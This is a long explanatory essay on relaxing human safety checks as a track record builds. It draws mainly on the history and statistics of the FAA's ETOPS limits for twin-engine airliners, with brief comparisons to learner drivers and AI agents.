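# Loosening required human checks as a safety record builds: twin-engine flight, driver licensing and AI agents

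## How a required check can be relaxed on evidence

Some safety rules start strict and loosen in stages as the people or machines they cover prove reliable. A twin-engine airliner must normally stay within one hour of a usable airport, but with approval it may fly three hours away because its engines so rarely stop. In many places, a teenager may drive alone after about a year of driving with an adult in the passenger seat. Aviation regulators calculate the rate of engine shutdowns per hour flown across the world fleet, whereas licensing authorities mostly wait for time to pass. They do not estimate how often a particular teenager will crash, and a year of driving would provide far too little data to do so.

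The airliner rule goes by the name ETOPS, for Extended Operations. The guidance for American airlines, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), contains every part that a scheme of this kind needs. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator.)

| Part of the scheme | In twin-engine flight |
| --- | --- |
| Starting limit | 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, on one engine |
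| Measure | In-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over 12 months |
| Minimum exposure | 250,000 engine-hours for the world fleet, plus 12 months of the airline's own operation |
| Threshold | 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute limit, less for longer ones |
| Size of step | 60 to 120 minutes, then 120 to 180 |
| Who decides | The FAA |
| Way back | An investigation if the rate climbs above the threshold, and possibly a shorter limit |

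Exposure, the amount of operation behind a record, has its own row because a count of failures means little without it. At the threshold rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 engine-hours would include about 12 shutdowns, enough to estimate a rate. If an airline flies only 10,000 engine-hours a year, a single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.1, double the threshold. The FAA takes this into account when it investigates a small fleet's high rate for a year.

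In this section, a promotion is a move to a looser stage and a demotion is a move back to a stricter one. Demotion is less automatic than it looks in the table, because the FAA judges each case. The FAA will not revoke an approval solely because of a high shutdown rate, and it need not penalise an airline for a fault in the engine's design. An airline may lose some of its permitted distance if its own maintenance or operating practices caused the shutdowns. How firmly the FAA judges matters, because a credible prospect of demotion can partly make up for thin evidence at the start. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose that developers put cars on the road with less confidence than traditional safety practice would require, and accept stricter monitoring afterwards in exchange. This trade is worthwhile only if bad monitoring results lead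 to a demotion.

### Four things that can be relaxed

People speak of "relaxing a check" when they mean any of four changes:

- They may loosen a restriction on operation, meaning a limit on where, when or how something runs. A longer distance from an airport is one example, and so is letting a new driver out after midnight.
- They may withdraw live supervision, where a person watches and can step in, like the adult in the passenger seat.
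- They may cut back the inspection of finished work, such as an inspector's examination of a new aircraft before delivery.
- They may stop asking for approval of single actions. An AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, may have to ask a person before it deletes a file, and its user can switch the question off.

ETOPS offers an indirect lesson about relaxing human checks (supervision, inspection and approval), because what it relaxes is a restriction, which limits the machine without requiring anyone to watch it. The pilots stayed in the cockpit, and the FAA added human checks as the distances grew. Normally no more than two to four hours before an extended flight, a specially trained person must certify by signature that the aircraft has passed an extra inspection.

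The difference also affects the evidence. There is little reason to expect an engine to stop more often because land is farther away, although a shutdown there matters more. A shutdown rate from short routes therefore carries over fairly well to long ones. Removing a supervisor, however, changes what is being measured. If a learner had no crashes in a year of driving with a parent, that record reflects the actions of both, since the parent may have shouted "brake" at the right moment a dozen times. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty with an automatic monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done without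 it. Deciding whether to withdraw a human supervisor likewise requires a record of interventions, with a judgment of whether each was needed, and a count of crashes cannot replace it.

Inspection and approval can be relaxed gradually, whereas a learner driver's supervising adult is either in the car or not. An inspector can go from examining every item to examining one in ten and still measure the defect rate from the sample.

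### What a record without failures can support

Often the record that someone offers for a promotion contains no failures at all, and the tempting estimate of the failure rate is then zero. A short calculation gives a better answer. Suppose a system has come through *n* trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The chance of a run this clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely the run. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would come up only one time in twenty:

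(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many clean trials. The bound is 1 in 100 after 300 clean trials, 1 in 1,000 after 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the risk ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. A surgeon whose record gave the higher bound had not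 operated often enough to know whether the risk was low. The approximation is good even for small numbers of trials. At 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

In other words, a clean record never rules out, at this level of confidence, an average of three failures over the next period of the same length. If a teenager has no crash in the first year, that record alone doesn't rule out a rate of three crashes a year. We believe the rate is lower because of what we know about other teenagers.

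The bound is a ceiling, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an analyst who uses upper 95% bounds in later predictions or decisions, in order to be cautious, may make worse decisions. The record is still useful after a single failure, because the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

The rule requires a very long record when the harm is very rare. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. ETOPS avoids this problem by measuring engine shutdowns, which happen often enough to give a usable rate and rarely hurt anyone.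 Anyone who copies this approach has to argue separately that the frequent event is a good guide to the rare disaster.

Bishop and colleagues suggest a more modest question: given a clean record of some length, how much further operation can we be confident will also be clean? The answer bears directly on how large a step to take. It depends on how sure the assessor was, before the system ran, that it contained no dangerous design fault, and they assume the worst about everything else. For 95% confidence in a clean next period, an assessor who began 92% sure can allow a period five times as long as the record, one who began 82% sure can allow a period equal to it, and one who began 50% sure can allow only a fifth of it. The case for a large step therefore rests mostly on the assessor's prior confidence, which is hard to justify for complex systems that learn from data. Under this method,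 a single mishap removes that confidence entirely.

### Where the assumptions fail

All of this holds if the trials are independent, conditions stay the same, and somebody notices the failures, but none of these can safely be assumed.

Independence fails when many trials are near copies of one another. If 30,000 clean trials are 300 different situations, each repeated a hundred times, the evidence supports a bound closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000. Independence fails more dangerously when a single fault can affect several supposedly separate safeguards at once. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". If two engines each stop once in 20,000 hours, and the stoppages are independent, both will stop within the same hour about once in 400 million hours. That figure no longer applies if one mechanic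 fits the same oil seal wrongly on both engines. The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid working on both engines in one maintenance visit. If they must, they should use separate mechanics, or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one who does both jobs, and then test the result.

Software has the same weakness. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. When 48 programs were run on a million test inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having three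 programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though the reduction would have been larger if the programs had failed independently.

Language models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. The effect is stronger with copies of one model. In the forecasting experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies of one AI agent can accumulate exposure very quickly, but much of it may be duplicated.

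Conditions change with the seasons, a software update or a new kind of user. Bishop and colleagues give the example of using a summer record to predict winter driving. An old record can still count after a change, but only with an argument that the new conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a way to make that argument explicit. The assessor states a probability that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old, and the calculation uses it. Relaxing a human check is itself a change of conditions, and people may also behave differently once they know that nobody is watching.

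Unnoticed failures weaken the conclusion a clean record can support, because the formula limits only the rate of failures that someone would have seen. If observers catch only one failure in ten, a clean record of 3,000 trials supports a bound of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Vague records are nearly as bad. A log may show that a car's safety monitor made a mistake without showing whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad find that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. For human checks, making sure that failures are noticed is probably the hardest condition to meet, since the person who stops checking is often the one who would have noticed them.

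### Premature steps and captured regulators

When a promotion goes wrong, critics tend to say that the industry got its way, and sometimes they are right. Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler thought this was normal: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Carpenter and Moss write in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture far too easily. Under their definition, which appears in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation must turn consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter adds in the online magazine ProMarket that capture comes in degrees, and that the purpose of the statute the regulator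 is supposed to carry out is one workable stand-in for "the public interest".

A regulator takes a premature step when it relaxes a rule before there is enough exposure to support the decision, for example by accepting 300 clean trials for a claim that needs 3,000. This is distinct from capture, and it can happen in good faith, out of optimism or bad statistics. We can detect a premature step by comparing the record with the threshold, but to establish capture we also need evidence about who influenced the decision and whether it fits a pattern.

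The industry's request for the change is also weak evidence of regulatory capture. The FAA says it allowed 120-minute flights in 1985 in response to the industry's desire to use more reliable twin-engine aircraft. Whether it was right to do so depends on how reliable the engines were. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. The letter proves only that Olney expected capture, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof that capture happened.

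Capture can also keep a rule strict. Economists have argued that large firms which have already paid to comply with a regulation want to keep it, since the cost keeps newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss want better evidence for that claim too, but the possibility means that keeping a human check despite a good track record doesn't necessarily serve the public interest.

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, regulatory capture is more likely where technology moves fast, firms know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, with AI a prime example. These conditions also make it harder to tell whether a regulator relaxed a check because it was captured or because it was hasty. If the firm has the only copy of the track record, outsiders cannot check how much exposure the record is based on, so they cannot tell whether the check was relaxed too early.

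## Twin-engine airliners: from 60 to 180 minutes from an airport

The American limit on how far twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport dates back to piston engines. Engine failures were common at the time, and a twin flew only marginally well on its remaining engine, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. From 1936 an airline had to show that it had landing fields at least every 100 miles along a route. By 1945 aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 45 minutes of an airport. In 1953 regulators settled on 60 minutes, at the speed the aircraft could hold with one engine stopped. The limit applied over land as well as water.

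According to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of ETOPS, a piston engine in 1952 failed about once in 4,000 hours, and a twin lost both engines about once in 8 million hours. At that rate, an airline with 200 twins, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect a double failure every 16 years. The 8 million figure follows from the single-engine failure rate if an airport is always an hour away. One engine or the other fails about twice in 4,000 hours, and the remaining engine then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing during the hour it takes to land. Multiplying that rate by that chance gives one double failure in 8 million hours.

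Larger piston engines also failed more often than small ones, which favoured aircraft with four small engines over those with two big ones. Jet engines did not have this drawback, and they lasted much longer. The FAA required jet engines to be overhauled every 1,000 hours in 1958 and every 8,000 by 1968. In the mid-1960s it exempted three-engine jets from the 60-minute rule. It kept the rule for twins, but this hardly restricted airlines while no twin had the range to cross an ocean.

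The Airbus A300, a wide-body twin that entered service in 1974, was useful on longer routes. Many countries followed a looser recommendation from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that twins stay within 90 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed of an aircraft with both engines running. From 1976 airlines flew A300s across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean under that recommendation. In 1977 Frank Borman, who ran Eastern Airlines, asked the FAA for at least 75 minutes. The FAA agreed for flights to the Caribbean, mainly because the region had plenty of airports, reliable radio and air traffic control, and mild weather.

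### Lynn Helms's objection

Boeing began to press for a longer limit in 1980, because its new 767 could serve Atlantic routes that had too few passengers to fill a 747. Lynn Helms, who headed the FAA until January 1984, told Boeing vice-president Dick Taylor that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water.

Helms made a technical argument at a conference in 1983. He said the main issue was what the remaining engine would have to do after a failure, not how reliable the engines were. One engine might burst and damage the aircraft, forcing it to descend to between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where icing is worst. The other engine would then have to keep the aircraft flying while also powering the electrical and hydraulic systems, the instruments and the de-icing. A low shutdown rate does not show that it can do all this. Helms thought that even 60 minutes might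 be too long.

Boeing responded with more equipment. By mid-1984 it was testing a 767 with a fourth electrical generator, driven by a hydraulic motor. The other three ran off the two engines and the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail. Taylor also proposed fire suppression in the cargo hold that would last for a whole diversion. According to DeSantis, these additions reportedly won Helms over before he left office.

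The FAA included both ideas in *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (AC 120-42, 1985), the guidance that first allowed 120 minutes. An aircraft needed at least three independent sources of electrical power, and enough cargo fire protection to last the longest diversion plus 15 minutes of holding and a landing. The FAA also made Helms's point that failures of other systems could be a bigger problem than engine failures.

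Not everyone accepted that more reliable engines justified flying farther from an airport. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel after the ground crew made a unit-conversion mistake, and the captain glided it to a former air base. Taylor correctly replied that a third or fourth engine would have stopped too. *Continuing the Etops Debate*, a paper critical of the FAA, objected instead that there is no such airfield in mid-ocean, and that the FAA had accepted better engines as a substitute for nearby emergency fields. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the old rule, because an hour's flying on one engine covers several hundred miles, far more than an airliner can glide.

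A representative of the British pilots' union said that statistics could not outweigh a philosophical objection to flying passengers over the sea on a single engine after a shutdown, which no authority would allow over land. *Twin-engine Transport Extended Range Operations* (1985), written from the pilot's viewpoint, expressed similar caution about computer-generated statistics on rare events. The international pilots' federation nevertheless accepted that twins could fly farther from an airport if their engines and systems proved reliable enough. McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, warned that economic gain could never make up for the harm of a premature extension. It had no long-range twin to sell at the time, so the existing limit also suited its business.

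### One approval for the aircraft, another for the airline

Since 1985 the FAA has required two approvals, one for the particular combination of aircraft and engine, which the manufacturer obtains, and one for the airline. Even a good engine will stop if a mechanic leaves it short of oil. An FAA official admitted surprise at the number of engine problems in the first six months. In three cases, crews had to shut down an engine because maintenance mistakes had caused an oil shortage. In one of these, mechanics had failed to tighten a part on a gearbox.

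The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its design rules, sets the present thresholds for the aircraft. The world fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, which may come from routes of any kind. The FAA may accept fewer hours if there is other good evidence, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft, and it later created a way to gain approval without a service record. The table compares these thresholds with the experience that the FAA (2007) lists for airlines under its 1988 guidance, AC 120-42A.

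| Longest diversion | Highest in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate for the aircraft and engine, per 1,000 engine-hours | What the airline needed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of flying at the 120-minute limit |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | A current 180-minute approval |

An engine with a rate of 0.05 qualifies only provisionally. Its manufacturer must list repairs and changes in procedure that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Once every ETOPS airline has made the changes, the world fleet has to stay at or below 0.02, according to the regulation as reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair firms. Approval for 120 minutes thus depends partly on a forecast, and the year at that limit gives the FAA time to see whether the repairs work. The figures for 120 and 180 minutes were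 unchanged in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors the federal code.

The FAA allowed twin-engine airliners to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport before it had a fixed limit on the rate of engine shutdowns. DeSantis places the 0.05 threshold in the draft guidance of 1984, but it is not in the version published in 1985. In its 2003 proposed rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes*, the FAA says it approved aircraft between 1985 and 1989 without a defined standard of engine reliability. Its target was to keep the chance of losing both engines from independent causes to no more than 1 in 100 million per hour. FAA specialists studied each shutdown, required a remedy for each significant fault, and then judged whether the engine could meet the target.

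### Two shutdowns on one flight

The risk of losing both engines takes only a few lines to work out. Let λ be the number of shutdowns per engine-hour, and take a flight of eight hours. With two engines running, the chance that one of them stops is about 2 × 8 × λ. The crew then heads for an airport *D* hours away, and the chance that the second engine stops on the way is *D* × λ. The chance of both is

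2 × 8 × *D* × λ².

At a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, λ is 0.00005, and with a two-hour diversion the risk is 8 in 100 million flights. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours and with a three-hour diversion, it is 1.9 in 100 million. The trade publication Defense Daily printed the second figure, which came from the statistician Pierre Sprey, but mistakenly described it as a risk per hour of engine operation rather than per flight.

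The longer limit therefore carried less than a quarter of the calculated risk. The calculation multiplies by the shutdown rate twice, once for each engine, but by the diversion time only once. Cutting the rate from 0.05 to 0.02 divides the risk by 6.25, while the extra hour of diversion multiplies it by 1.5. If the FAA had only kept this risk constant, it could have let twin-engine aircraft with the better engine fly 12.5 hours from an airport.

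Dividing by the flight's eight hours gives the risk per hour. With 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and an airport 120 minutes away, the risk is exactly 1 in 100 million, the 1985 target. The risk for the piston twins of 1952, an hour from an airport, was about 12 times that target and about 50 times the risk for a jet twin that just meets the 180-minute standard.

This calculation is rough. It overstates the risk by treating every shutdown as if it happened at the farthest point of the route, but understates it by ignoring the extra strain on the second engine once the first has stopped. In 1985 the FAA allowed its specialists to raise the assumed rate for the second engine if the data justified it.

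By 2003 the FAA was using a fuller formula, which multiplied the length of the route by the average diversion distance and by the square of the shutdown rate. Halving the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore allows four times the average diversion distance at the same risk. At 0.01, a typical airliner has about two shutdowns in its working life, and they are very unlikely to happen on the same flight. The working group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators that advised the FAA concluded that, at that rate, independent engine failures no longer justified limiting the distance. It still advised twins to stay within 180 minutes of an airport where they could.

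Once engines are this reliable, a lower shutdown rate is little further evidence that a long route is safe. The FAA put the historical rate of cargo and baggage fires at about one in 10 million flight hours. That is some 40 times the calculated rate of a double shutdown, assuming 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a 180-minute limit. Engine problems caused only about one diversion in four, according to Defense Daily's summary of the working group's report. The extra hour matters more for a fire than for an engine failure, because the fire suppression system has to last until the aircraft lands.

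### When one cause stops both engines

All these figures assume independent shutdowns. Suppose instead that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that stops the other engine as well. At a rate of 0.02, the chance of a first shutdown on an eight-hour flight is 3.2 in 10,000, so common causes add 32 in 100 million to the risk. That is about 17 times the figure for independent failures. (Defense Daily made the ratio 1,668 on the same assumption, but its result fits a common cause in one shutdown in ten.)

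Even if only one shutdown in 17,000 had a cause common to both engines, the calculated risk would double. An engine type with a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have to run for more than 800 million hours to produce 17,000 shutdowns. The FAA asks for 250,000 hours before approval, so it cannot learn from the shutdown record whether the assumption of independence is close enough to the truth.

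Causes that shut down both engines also weaken the argument for the longer limit, because the risk from them falls in proportion to the shutdown rate rather than to its square. If one shutdown in 1,000 has such a cause, a flight under the 180-minute standard is still safer than one under the 120-minute standard, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4.2.

In its 2003 proposal, the FAA called common-cause failures, cascading failures and fuel exhaustion the biggest threat to long flights. In a cascading failure, one engine fails and a worn second engine then gives out because the crew has to demand more power from it. A third or fourth engine offers little protection against most of these threats. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three of its engines after mechanics wrongly installed the same small part, a magnetic detector of metal chips, on each. Volcanic ash over Alaska badly damaged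 all four engines of a 747. In August 2001, an Air Transat A330 leaked its fuel over the Atlantic and glided to the Azores with both engines stopped.

Besides separating mechanics, the FAA's design and procedural remedies include cautious fuel loading, engines that can withstand heavy rain and hail, and close monitoring of engine condition. The FAA later added a warning to the crew when fuel falls below what the flight needs. Each remedy responds to a known cause, and nobody can say how much risk remains from causes that have not yet appeared.

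The safety record of ETOPS flights cannot settle the matter either. DeSantis judged in 2013, after millions of such flights, that none had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. By the 3/*n* rule, three million flights without a loss support an upper bound of one in a million on the risk of loss per flight. That is reassuring, but it is about 50 times the calculated risk of a double shutdown.

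### How much 250,000 hours can tell

The shutdown rate itself is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, 250,000 engine-hours produce only five shutdowns, so chance has a large effect on the measured rate. An engine with a true rate of 0.03, 50% above the threshold, would have about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer shutdowns over those hours. Even at 0.04, double the threshold, the chance would be about one in 15.

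The 95% upper bound after five shutdowns in 250,000 hours is 0.042 per 1,000 hours. Using that rate in the calculation for a three-hour diversion gives a risk of about 8.5 in 100 million. So even on a pessimistic reading of the minimum record, the risk at 180 minutes is about the same as the risk the FAA had accepted for 120 minutes with a rate of exactly 0.05. But because the calculation squares the rate, a true rate 2.1 times the estimate makes the risk 4.4 times as high.

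The FAA used engineering judgment as well as the shutdown count, and its 1985 guidance described statistics as a complement to that judgment. Five shutdowns are a small sample for statistics, but engineers can take each engine apart and find out what happened. This approach has some merit, since an engine with a cured fault should do better than its past record. But a repair can look convincing on paper and fail in service, which is a reason to keep counting shutdowns after approval.

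### The push for 180 minutes

By 1987 manufacturers and airlines wanted a limit longer than 120 minutes. The existing limit kept twins off the route from the American mainland to Hawaii, and when weather closed the airports in Iceland or Greenland, twins crossing the Atlantic had to take a longer track to the south. Some also argued that a longer limit would be safer, because a crew in trouble could choose a more distant airport with better weather.

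General Electric's engines on the 767 had never caused a shutdown during the part of an ETOPS flight more than an hour from an airport, though one of the two models, the CF6-80A, had shut down 27 times in other flying. The count of zero is weak evidence because engines spend only a small share of their hours that far from an airport. The FAA's rate avoids this problem by including every shutdown on every route.

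Jerald Davis, of the FAA's flight standards office, wanted a longer record from more airlines. He pointed out that no combination of aircraft and engine had yet reached a million engine-hours. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a million hours would have produced 20 shutdowns and usefully lowered the upper bound on the rate from 0.042 to 0.029.

The most thorough criticism came from a study that the FAA had itself commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Simpson and Ausrotas (1987), in *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft*, reviewed the programme at the request of the FAA's Administrator and finished in April 1987. DeSantis reports their main objections:

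- The FAA had no "clear statement of how risk is being assessed in ETOPS", and the risk models that ICAO's study group had drawn up lacked rigour and detail.
- The limit assumed still air. A strong headwind could lengthen a two-hour diversion by 20% or more, while the fire suppression might last for little more than the two hours.
- The FAA did not make airlines fly a test diversion on one engine. Airlines that did so voluntarily found problems, and otherwise the first real trial of a procedure might take place with passengers on board.

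The last objection needs qualifying, because the 1985 guidance did call for a demonstration of a complete loss of thrust on one engine, although the FAA would accept a simulation instead. The FAA's current rules require a flight test for each new combination of aircraft and engine, with one engine stopped and the worst likely failures of other systems. Headwinds have also mattered in practice. In March 2003, a United Airlines 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew on the other for 177 minutes against the wind before landing safely in Hawaii.

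The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, asked for the study under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA at first resisted and did not release it until April 1988, a year after its completion. Meanwhile, three 767s had to divert within four days in January 1988, two of them on ETOPS flights. In February a new Administrator, Allan McArtor, told his staff to speed up work on the 180-minute limit and finish by the autumn. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* wrote that the FAA had been under strong pressure from manufacturers who wanted larger markets. The FAA published AC 120-42A on 30 December 1988.

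The terms of the new guidance suggest that the industry did not simply get its way, although the sequence of events looks bad for the FAA. The FAA set a fixed maximum engine shutdown rate for the first time, and the maximum for 180 minutes was less than half that for 120. An airline also had to complete a year at 120 minutes first. The minimum record was thin but adequate for judging independent failures, because the stricter threshold left a margin for error. The FAA would have learned very little about common-cause failures by waiting a few more years.

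The delay in giving pilots the study is harder to defend. They were among the few outsiders with the knowledge and motive to challenge the FAA's reasoning, but they didn't receive it until two months after McArtor had ordered his staff to hurry. They still had eight months before the decision.

### Keeping watch after approval

After approval, the FAA monitors the in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate, measured in shutdowns per engine-hour, as a rolling 12-month average. Manufacturers calculate it for the world fleet, and each airline calculates it for its own aircraft. If the world fleet's rate rises above its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. The FAA can order repairs or withdraw the aircraft type's ETOPS approval.

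The FAA gives an example of how one engine shutdown can distort a small airline's rate. Ten twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. One shutdown puts the rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01, and the shutdown stays in the average for 12 months. A fleet of 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit.

Automatic demotion would punish many good small airlines and miss a few bad ones, because chance strongly affects how many shutdowns a small airline has in a year. If the small airline's true rate were exactly 0.01, it would have at least one shutdown, and so exceed the limit, in about half of all years. If its true rate were half that, it would still exceed the limit in about three years out of ten. If its true rate were 0.03, it would have no shutdowns in about one year in nine.

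For this reason, the FAA will not revoke an airline's approval on the rate alone. The airline has to investigate each shutdown and report what it has done to prevent another. If more follow and the FAA doubts that the remedies are working, it looks for a common cause or a systemic fault in the airline's ETOPS programme. If it finds one, any demotion lasts until the airline has fixed it. A single event can also justify action while the rate is still below the limit. The drawback of this flexibility is that neither the airline nor the public can know in advance exactly what will lead to a demotion.

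Crews can also affect the IFSD rate. Defense Daily pointed out that a pilot who sees a warning may throttle an engine back to idle instead of shutting it down. The event then isn't counted, and the flight may even continue to its destination, but a failing engine that keeps turning could break up. Defense Daily suggested tracking a second rate that included idled engines. The FAA's 1985 guidance had already called for data on engines that pilots throttled back, so its specialists could take such cases into account.

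### Did the rules make engines better?

Before ETOPS, the FAA regarded 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours as the best the industry could achieve. By 2007 it reported rates of 0.01 or lower. ETOPS traffic grew from fewer than 1,000 flights a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA credits the lower shutdown rates to better designs and energetic maintenance, which manufacturers introduced to keep the world fleet below the ETOPS limits.

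This is the regulator's judgment of its own programme, and jet engines had been improving for decades without it. Airlines also had their own reasons to avoid shutdowns. At a seminar in 1991, airline staff put the average cost of one at $850,000, more than a typical aircraft earned in profit in a year. But shutdowns had also been expensive before 1985. ETOPS added a specific figure to reach and rewarded airlines that reached it with access to profitable routes.

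The closest thing to a comparison comes from United Airlines, which applied ETOPS maintenance practices to its four-engine 747s even though they were exempt from ETOPS. United told a symposium in 1991 that engine shutdowns on those aircraft had fallen greatly. This is one airline's account, without a control group, but it supports the FAA's explanation better than the general trend does, because United had changed how it maintained engines that were already in service.

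## Approval before the record exists: the Boeing 777 and after

The 1988 rules were written on the assumption that a new airliner would spend its first years on shorter routes. This was a serious obstacle for the Boeing 777, a large twin that Boeing launched in October 1990 to replace ageing three- and four-engine aircraft on long routes. The rules required 250,000 engine-hours, which 34 twins would take a year to accumulate if each flew ten hours a day. Each airline would also have needed two years with its own 777s to reach 180-minute approval.

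Airlines could fly the 777's competitors across the Pacific on delivery, because the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had three engines and the Airbus A340 had four. DeSantis quotes an industry observer who thought no airline wanted to buy an aircraft and then wait two or three years to use it fully. Pratt & Whitney had already lost an engine order from Qantas to General Electric because its engine was about a year short of the hours it needed for ETOPS.

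Boeing therefore asked for 180-minute approval from the 777's first day in service, an arrangement known as early ETOPS. Tony Broderick, a senior FAA official, was willing to consider it, but said in 1990 that he would not sign a contract to buy or sell an aircraft that depended on it. He had reason to be cautious, because two engine makers had already made similar proposals to the FAA and neither engine had lived up to expectations, although one had a very low shutdown rate at first.

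### What replaced the missing record

The FAA set out the terms in *Special Conditions* (1994), rules for the 777 alone. It combined five requirements and considered none of them sufficient by itself.

Earlier rules required an aircraft to keep flying safely after losing an engine, so designers had no strong reason to prevent engine shutdowns. On the 777, they had to design out failures that could cause a shutdown. DeSantis reports that Boeing set a maximum shutdown rate and allotted part of it to each component.

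Boeing also had to show how the 777 avoided each fault that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft. A commenter objected that such lessons become less useful as a new design departs from the old ones. The FAA partly agreed, but replied that some lessons apply across designs, such as designing connectors so that nobody can cross-connect them.

Tests then had to show that the remedies worked. One engine of each type ran through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. Because a ground test cannot reproduce conditions at altitude, the aircraft also made 1,000 flights simulating airline service, at least 500 of which had to use the same engine or another well-worn one. Crews and mechanics had to follow the published manuals, so the flights tested the instructions as well as the aircraft. United, the first customer, flew 90 of the flights, according to Norris, who covered the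 programme for Flight International. The 777 also made eight 180-minute diversions on one engine. Those 24 hours equalled all the diversion time that 767s had accumulated in their first five years of ETOPS.

Finally, Boeing had to track every problem that could affect the safety of a long flight and prove a remedy for each before approval. If an engine failure in testing called for a major redesign, the FAA could delay the approval or allow a shorter distance. The tracking continued for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in passenger service, the same amount that the FAA would otherwise have required before approval. During that period, a test engine always had to have more use than the most heavily used engine in any airline's fleet. This may be the best idea in the scheme, because wear would appear on the test stand before it appeared in passenger service.

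### What the tests could not prove

No affordable test programme could have measured the shutdown rate. By May 1995 Boeing's test aircraft had flown a little over 3,000 hours, or about 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound would have been 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the threshold for 180-minute approval. At the same confidence level, eight successful diversions alone show only that the chance of failure on the next one could be as high as 31%.

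A commenter asked the FAA to write the usual shutdown rate into the conditions, but the FAA declined because it saw no way to calculate the rate with enough confidence. Instead, a board of FAA specialists compared the types and frequency of faults in testing with those on twins already approved for 180 minutes. This comparison was the remaining one of the five requirements.

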